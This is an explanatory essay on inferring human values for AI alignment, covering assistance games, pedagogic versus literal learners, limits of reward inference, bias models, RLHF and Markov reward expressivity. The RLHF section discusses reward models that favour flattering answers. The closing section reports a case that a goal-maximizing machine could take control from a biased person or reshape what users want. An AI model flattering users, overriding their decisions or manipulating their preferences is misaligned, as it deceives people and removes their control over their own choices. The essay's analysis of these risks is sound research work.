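Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games, which treat teaching and learning as a single problem. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. Both know the prior probability of each possible function. Since both gain when the robot understands what the person wants, the person has an incentive to teach and the robot has an incentive to learn.

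The researchers use a small example to prove that, in such a game, it can be a mistake for a person to choose the action that would be best if she were alone. A person wants paperclips and staples, and she values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She moves first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

If θ is 0.49, she likes staples slightly more. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects her to ignore it would take two staples as a sign that staples are worth much more to her, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Standard IRL assumes that she would never give up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

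Fisac and colleagues solve such games for a person who teaches and a robot that expects to be taught. They model the person as noisily rational and assume she values an action partly for the help she will get once the robot has learned from it. The robot makes the same assumption when it interprets her actions. Because her choices and the robot's interpretation depend on each other, the algorithm looks for a consistent pair, working backward from the end of the task.

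In their kitchen example, the person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad, and she waits instead of chopping spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this to revise its guess. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so it switches to soup. With four recipes and β = 5, the person and the pragmatic robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the person ignored the robot's beliefs and the robot used standard IRL. When the person's actions were much noisier (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

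The people in these kitchens were simulated and followed the assumed formula exactly. Fisac and colleagues also note that a game can have several solutions. For example, a person could press a blue button to ask for a blue object or for a red one, and either convention works if the robot shares it.

Fisac's model and Ho's both build on earlier research into how people teach by example, and both include a teacher who anticipates how a learner will update its beliefs. In Fisac's model the person informs the robot only as far as this helps their joint task, while Ho's teacher places a separate value, κ, on being understood. Ho's experiments add evidence that real people teach this way without training. They also produced recordings of this teaching, which made it possible to test a pragmatic learner on real people rather than on teachers designed to suit it.

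### The case for a literal learner

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ran that test with the tile-crossing data from 2016 and the models and settings from 2018. They asked whether it is worse to mistake a teacher for someone who is just doing the task, or the reverse. Ho shared his code and commented on a draft.

Their opening example is a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who isn't teaching uses each surface half the time, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she isn't teaching, puts the probability that grass is forbidden at 2/3. A pragmatic robot, which assumes she is teaching, is certain that grass is forbidden, because a teacher would have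 walked on it if she could. The literal robot is right but too cautious if she is teaching, and the pragmatic robot may be certain of something false if she isn't.

They also proved a general ranking. Here, the teacher is the person the pragmatic learner assumes it is facing, and the non-teacher is the person the literal learner assumes. The pragmatic learner does at least as well with the teacher as the literal learner does, because it is the best response to her. The literal learner does at least as well with the teacher as with the non-teacher, because teaching is meant to help it. With the non-teacher, the literal learner is the best response, so it does at least as well as the pragmatic learner. A literal learner facing a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic learner facing a non-teacher.

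The ranking is weaker support for literal learners than it may seem. These invented payoffs satisfy it:

| | Person teaches | Person does not teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic learner | 100 | 58 |
| Literal learner | 60 | 59 |

The literal learner has the better worst case, 59 against the pragmatic learner's 58. But if half of all people teach, the pragmatic learner averages 79 and the literal learner 59.5. A designer who wants good results on average needs to know how many people teach and how large the differences between the learners are, and the proof doesn't establish either.

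The pragmatic learner should have done best with people who were trying to teach, and in simulations with model teachers it did. With real teachers, the literal learner was slightly more accurate, though the difference was not statistically significant. The study therefore shows only that the expected advantage of pragmatic learning did not appear, not that literal learning is better with teachers.

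Part of the reason is that people varied. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the participants in the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal learner at 90%, so the real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways.

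Giving the learner a more accurate model did not help either. A mixture of teaching and plain action predicted people's paths far better than either model alone, yet a learner that used the mixture inferred rewards no better. Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen. A model predicts well if it gives each action about the right probability, but inferring rewards depends on how that probability changes from one reward function to another. This is a serious difficulty for Ho's argument, which tends to treat a better account of behavior as a better tool for finding out what people want, although prediction and inference did improve together in the Lunar Lander experiment.

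The objection applies to one model of teaching, on one grid, with 29 people in the showing group. Ho and colleagues had chosen the model's settings to make simulated paths resemble human ones, not to help a learner recover the right rewards. Their human observers did slightly better when told that the demonstrator was teaching, and they showed no sign of doing worse when this was false. The instruction may only have made them pay closer attention, but the result gives some reason to think that a better pragmatic learner is possible.

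### When teachers do not model the learner

Real teachers may differ from the model because planning a belief-directed demonstration takes so much effort. A person has to track what the learner thinks and predict how every step would change it. In *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, Sevan Harootonian, Ho and colleagues ask when people reason about the learner's mind in this way, which psychologists call mentalizing, and when they use an easier rule of thumb.

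In the task, the teacher sees a learner's route through a network of points with rewards attached, and reveals one connection to help the learner plan a better route. A teacher who mentalizes infers from the route which connections the learner doesn't know. One who relies on a heuristic might just point to a large reward, whether or not the learner already knows the way there. In *Modeling Cognitive Strategies in Teaching*, an earlier report on this research, Harootonian, Niv and colleagues (2024) conclude that people adapt how they think while teaching to avoid mental effort. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task and fitted the same models of teaching to their choices.

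A pragmatic learner can misinterpret a teacher who uses a rule of thumb. If the teacher mentions one connection but not another, the learner may conclude that she thinks it already knows the other, when she never considered what it knows. The remedy that fits Ho's wider program is to apply resource rationality to teaching, so that the learner estimates how much thought the teacher put into a hint before deciding how much to infer from it. Milli and Dragan instead suggest using simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

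## Whether a cognitive model is necessary, and whether it is enough

A machine has to infer something about a teacher's mind from her behavior to judge how much thought she put into a hint. Every method in Ho's program involves this kind of inference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone cannot determine the answer, however much the machine observes.

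### Behavior fits every set of values

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns her wants into actions, including all her biases. Her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, is then

p(R) = π

If the machine already knows the observed policy π perfectly, further observation cannot help. For any reward function R, some planner yields π, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π.

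Take a woman who always drinks tea in the morning and coffee after lunch. Each of these explanations predicts every cup:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea in the morning, coffee after lunch | She takes what she wants most |
| Anything but those two | She takes what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine |
| Coffee at both times | She chooses well after lunch, but in the morning she is in a hurry and takes the nearest drink, which is tea |

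A machine that wanted to please her would bring tea tomorrow morning on the first explanation and coffee on the last.

The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The explanations in the first three rows need little more than a record of her behavior and one short instruction, so they are close to the shortest possible. Every explanation has an opposite of almost the same length, in which every reward changes sign and the planner seeks the lowest total instead of the highest. The explanation in the fourth row is longer because it must specify when she hurries and how much that affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they do not prove, that the explanations people find reasonable are usually long in this way.

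This supports Ho's first premise, that inferring values requires a model of how values produce behavior. The noisy-rational model avoids the problem only by assuming a planner. But the proof also applies to cognitive scientists, who cannot discover people's planners without assuming something about what people want.

A list of choices leaves out some of the evidence psychologists have about preferences. Ho and Griffiths cite research in which people infer preferences from both the decision and how long it took. If one woman picks tea at once and another picks it after hesitating for ten seconds, the first probably has the stronger preference for tea.

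Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. A player has a very strong hand, which loses only if her opponent holds two particular cards, and she decides to call. She may want the money and be judging by the odds. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and be judging by how confident he is that he has the better hand. Her choice is the same in both cases, but an observer who knew how she reached it could tell them apart. An eye tracker, for example, might show whether she was studying the cards or his face.

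Even so, the reversal of signs applies to this evidence too, because glances and pauses are also behavior, and a planner that seeks low reward could produce the same ones. In the laboratory, psychologists get around this by assuming they know what participants want. In Ho's maze experiments, the researchers assume that people want to reach the goal in few steps, and the memory tests reveal how people plan only under that assumption. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out the same difficulty in testing reward inference on real people. A researcher would need to know people's true rewards, but could learn these only from behavior or reports that the same biases may distort.

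Psychology therefore still requires an assumption, but it is easier to defend the claim that people playing for points want points than the claim that people are noisily rational everywhere. A machine could estimate how people plan in settings where their goals are fairly clear, then use that estimate where their goals are less clear, provided that people plan the same way in both.

In a more general reply, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that resource rationality may avoid the problem because it limits which planners are plausible. Someone who worked out what she wanted least and then chose it would be an implausible planner, for example, because she would be spending mental effort to make herself worse off.

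This still assumes that people's thinking serves their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people must share some of them, since they so often agree about what others want. Cognitive scientists can identify these shared assumptions, but showing that they are correct is harder. Armstrong and Mindermann note that judgments about what is rational vary between cultures, and that the order of the questions can change even people's judgments of their own values.

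### When the model is slightly wrong

A detailed model makes more specific predictions than a vague one, so it can be wrong in more ways. Hong and colleagues proved a bound on the damage from such errors, but the bound assumes that exactly one reward function fits the person best. This assumption sets aside the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

Their measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes false confidence heavily. In a given situation it is

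Σ P(a) × log(P(a) / M(a))

where P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, M(a) is the probability that the model gives it, and the sum covers all the actions. Suppose a woman takes a detour 10% of the time. A model that puts the chance at 5% has an error of about 0.02. One that puts it at 0.01% has an error of about 0.60, nearly 29 times as large. A cognitive model that all but rules out something people actually do can therefore be worse than a cruder model that leaves room for it.

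Hong and colleagues also simulated people who underestimated how often they would slip while crossing a grid with lava. These people headed for a distant goal even when stopping at a nearer reward was safer. If a reward-learning algorithm uses a model in which people know the risk, it can overestimate how much they want the goal. In these simulations, and in others with shortsighted people, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

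Chan and colleagues found larger losses. They simulated eight departures from perfect rationality, including random error, optimism, shortsightedness and the illusion of control. When a learner treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, it could end up with worse estimates than it started with. In one example, a shortsighted person takes a small reward nearby because she does not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A learner that assumes she is noisily rational infers that the larger reward cannot be worth much more to her.

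They also found that a bias can make values easier to infer if the learner knows about it. In their driving simulation, a driver who plans far ahead merges between two cars however much she cares about speed. A shortsighted driver merges if she cares little about speed but starts to overtake if she cares a lot, so her behavior reveals more about her values. The learner had to choose among four reward functions. Their figures imply that it typically gave the right one a probability of 50% when the driver planned three steps ahead, 44% when she planned five, and 25%, no better than guessing, when she planned seven.

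In the first set of simulations, every departure except a distorted perception of gains and losses beat perfect rationality at some strength, making seven of the eight. The learner often did better than the noisy-rational model without being given the exact strength of a bias. It could do better even when it assumed the wrong form of shortsightedness.

These results support Ho's third premise, that systematic errors in the model become systematic errors in the inferred values. They give less support to the fourth, that cognitive science can supply a model that is both accurate and general. Each of Chan and colleagues' simulated people had a single bias, and the learner had approximate information about which one. Real people have several at once, and no established procedure identifies the mixture. Chan and colleagues add that a learner needs a precise model to gain the extra information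 that a bias can provide. Milli and Dragan's results with real teachers showed that predicting behavior well is not a sufficient test of a model.

### Learning the model from data

An engineer might skip the theory and train a neural network on a large record of human choices. Ho and Griffiths review how well this works for gambles. In a 2015 competition, researchers predicted how often people would choose one gamble over another. With 90 pairs of gambles to learn from, models built by psychologists and economists tended to beat standard machine learning. The winning model combined several known heuristics. When a later competition provided 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning won.

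Joshua Peterson, Griffiths and others then collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs. They used neural networks to find the best possible version of each classic theory. For expected utility theory, the network could learn any function for how much people value an amount of money. For prospect theory, it could also learn how people distort probabilities. When trained on all the data, a network not based on any theory predicted choices better than every existing psychological model. But a mixture of the classic theories predicted them equally well with far less data.

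On this evidence, theory is a substitute for data, so it is valuable where data are scarce but not necessary. The gamble networks also solve an easier problem than value alignment. They predict what people will choose, whereas inferring values requires information about how people would behave under each possible reward function. A record of choices does not contain that information unless someone already knows what the people wanted.

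Ho helped to test a learned model in a cooperative setting, where everyone's goal was known. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and deliver it on a dish for 20 points. AI agents often learn such games by playing with copies of themselves. This can prepare them well to beat people, since an opponent's mistake usually helps them, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake does harm, especially if the agent did not expect it.

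The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained an agent to cook alongside that network. In a study with 60 people, this agent scored higher in three kitchens than agents trained only with other agents, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. In one kitchen, the agent trained with copies of itself used only the top pot, and waited there for soup while its human partner filled the bottom one.

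The imitation network contained no account of attention, memory or intention, so the experiment supports modeling people but not any particular theory of how they think. Carroll and colleagues consider another explanation, that a more random partner prepared the agent for a wider range of situations. They think this is unlikely but do not rule it out.

Carroll and colleagues also tried agents that computed nearly optimal plans around a model of their partner. These agents worked well with an exact model of the simulated partner, but got stuck in loops with a model trained on different games played by similar people. The researchers suggest that a theory of how people reason might help a learned model handle situations missing from its data, which would give cognitive science a supporting role.

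The shared score also meant that the problem left out differences in what partners value. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a partner who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. The agent had trained with many partners, but they all pursued the official score, so their variety did not prepare it for her preference. It ignored her tomatoes and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

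### Comparisons between answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) raises the same questions on a larger scale. A language model produces two answers to a request, and a person chooses the better one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

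P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. This is the noisy-rational model for two options, the same formula that gave the woman in the cafeteria an 88% chance of choosing tea.

Suppose raters prefer a flattering answer to an accurate one 73% of the time. With β = 1, the reward model will score the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the raters would change their minds after checking the facts, that score is wrong, and more comparisons of the same kind will only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

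In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that known distortions in human judgment carry over into the feedback developers use. They say current training achieves only shallow alignment, citing AI systems' tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They also write that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of judgment to open-ended text, and that cognitive science has had a limited role in building the most advanced systems. Researchers have therefore mostly not tested whether a better model of raters would produce a better language model. Horter and colleagues' 2026 proposal to alter β addresses only part of the problem, by giving doubtful comparisons less influence.

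Human comparisons are also no longer the only source of feedback. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges answers using principles written by people. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically. Such methods reduce the direct effect of raters' biases, and they are the most serious practical challenge to the claim that alignment requires a cognitive model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that they might work because language models seem to pick up much of what people mean by words such as "helpful" from human text. But the judging model has also learned from people, and someone still has to decide whether it interprets the principles as their writers intended.

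Ho's experiments on mazes and driving do not show that a model of limited attention can correct the judgments of someone comparing two long answers. A maze with twenty obstacles instead of seven would have over a million possible construals, and a page of text has no fixed list of parts to include or leave out. The idea is still plausible, because a rater with little time will miss details in much the same way as a person planning a route. What raters overlook will matter more as AI systems produce work that people cannot fully check.

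### Wants that no reward function can express

All these methods, including Ho's, represent what people want by a reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Ho co-wrote, examines the limits of that choice. A Markov reward function gives points based only on the current state and action, and the paper proves that some tasks cannot be expressed this way. One such task is to cross a grid by always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The right move depends on the previous move, which cannot be determined from the current square alone.

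A version of another of their examples shows why. A woman wants fish for dinner on exactly one of two evenings and does not care which. Suppose fish is worth a points on the first evening and c on the second, and any other dish is worth b on the first and d on the second. Her two acceptable plans must have the same score, M, so a + d = b + c = M. Fish on both evenings scores a + c, and no fish scores b + d. These scores add up to 2M, so they cannot both be less than M. Whatever the point values, at least one plan she rejects scores no lower than the plans she wants.

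The easiest solution is to add information to the state, such as what she ate the night before, so that the reward function can deduct points for repetition. Abel and colleagues caution that rewards based on whole histories become hard to learn as the histories grow longer. Another solution is to give the reward several components. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that such rewards can always characterize a set of deterministic policies. Ho's case for modeling the planner still holds with either change, but the planner would have to work with more than a single number for each step.

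Another of their theorems bears more directly on alignment. Some tasks can be expressed by a reward function in each of several environments, but not by the same one in all of them. A reward function inferred in one situation may therefore not carry over to another.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object on philosophical grounds. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. Their example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a small payment for moving would be enough to make the person choose to move, but for many people it would not be. The noisy-rational model cannot represent this, so if such people split evenly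 between the options, it will infer that the two lives have equal value.

Their alternative is itself a model of how people think. A person first judges the options by separate standards, such as freedom and security, then weighs those judgments against one another as far as she can, and decides. The objection is therefore hard to use against Ho's general position, because it suggests that alignment needs a fuller account of human thought than the one he has used. His account explains mistakes in pursuing a goal but not how people come to have the goal.

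### From what people want to what a machine should do

Even a perfect account of someone's wants would not settle how a machine should act on them. If a machine knows that Alice would prefer the bakery and that she hasn't noticed the door is unlocked, it could tell her, take her there, or sell that information to the fast-food place.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a more troubling case. If a person pursues her goals badly, a machine designed only to achieve those goals has a reason to take control from her. The better it models her biases, the more often it will find that it could do better than she does. Even if its model of her biases is entirely correct, the reward function it inferred from her other choices may leave out any desire she has to make her own decisions.

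A machine can also change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that preferences shift with age, circumstances and how a question is asked, and argue that people form them partly through the technology they use. A recommendation system could satisfy its users by learning their tastes or by giving them tastes that are easier to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran argue that a standard based only on expressed preferences cannot distinguish between these two systems.

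Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good assistant, for example, would sometimes warn a user instead of obeying her. Cognitive science could help such an assistant recognize when she has overlooked something, but it could not determine when the assistant is entitled to interfere or whose wishes should come first when people disagree.
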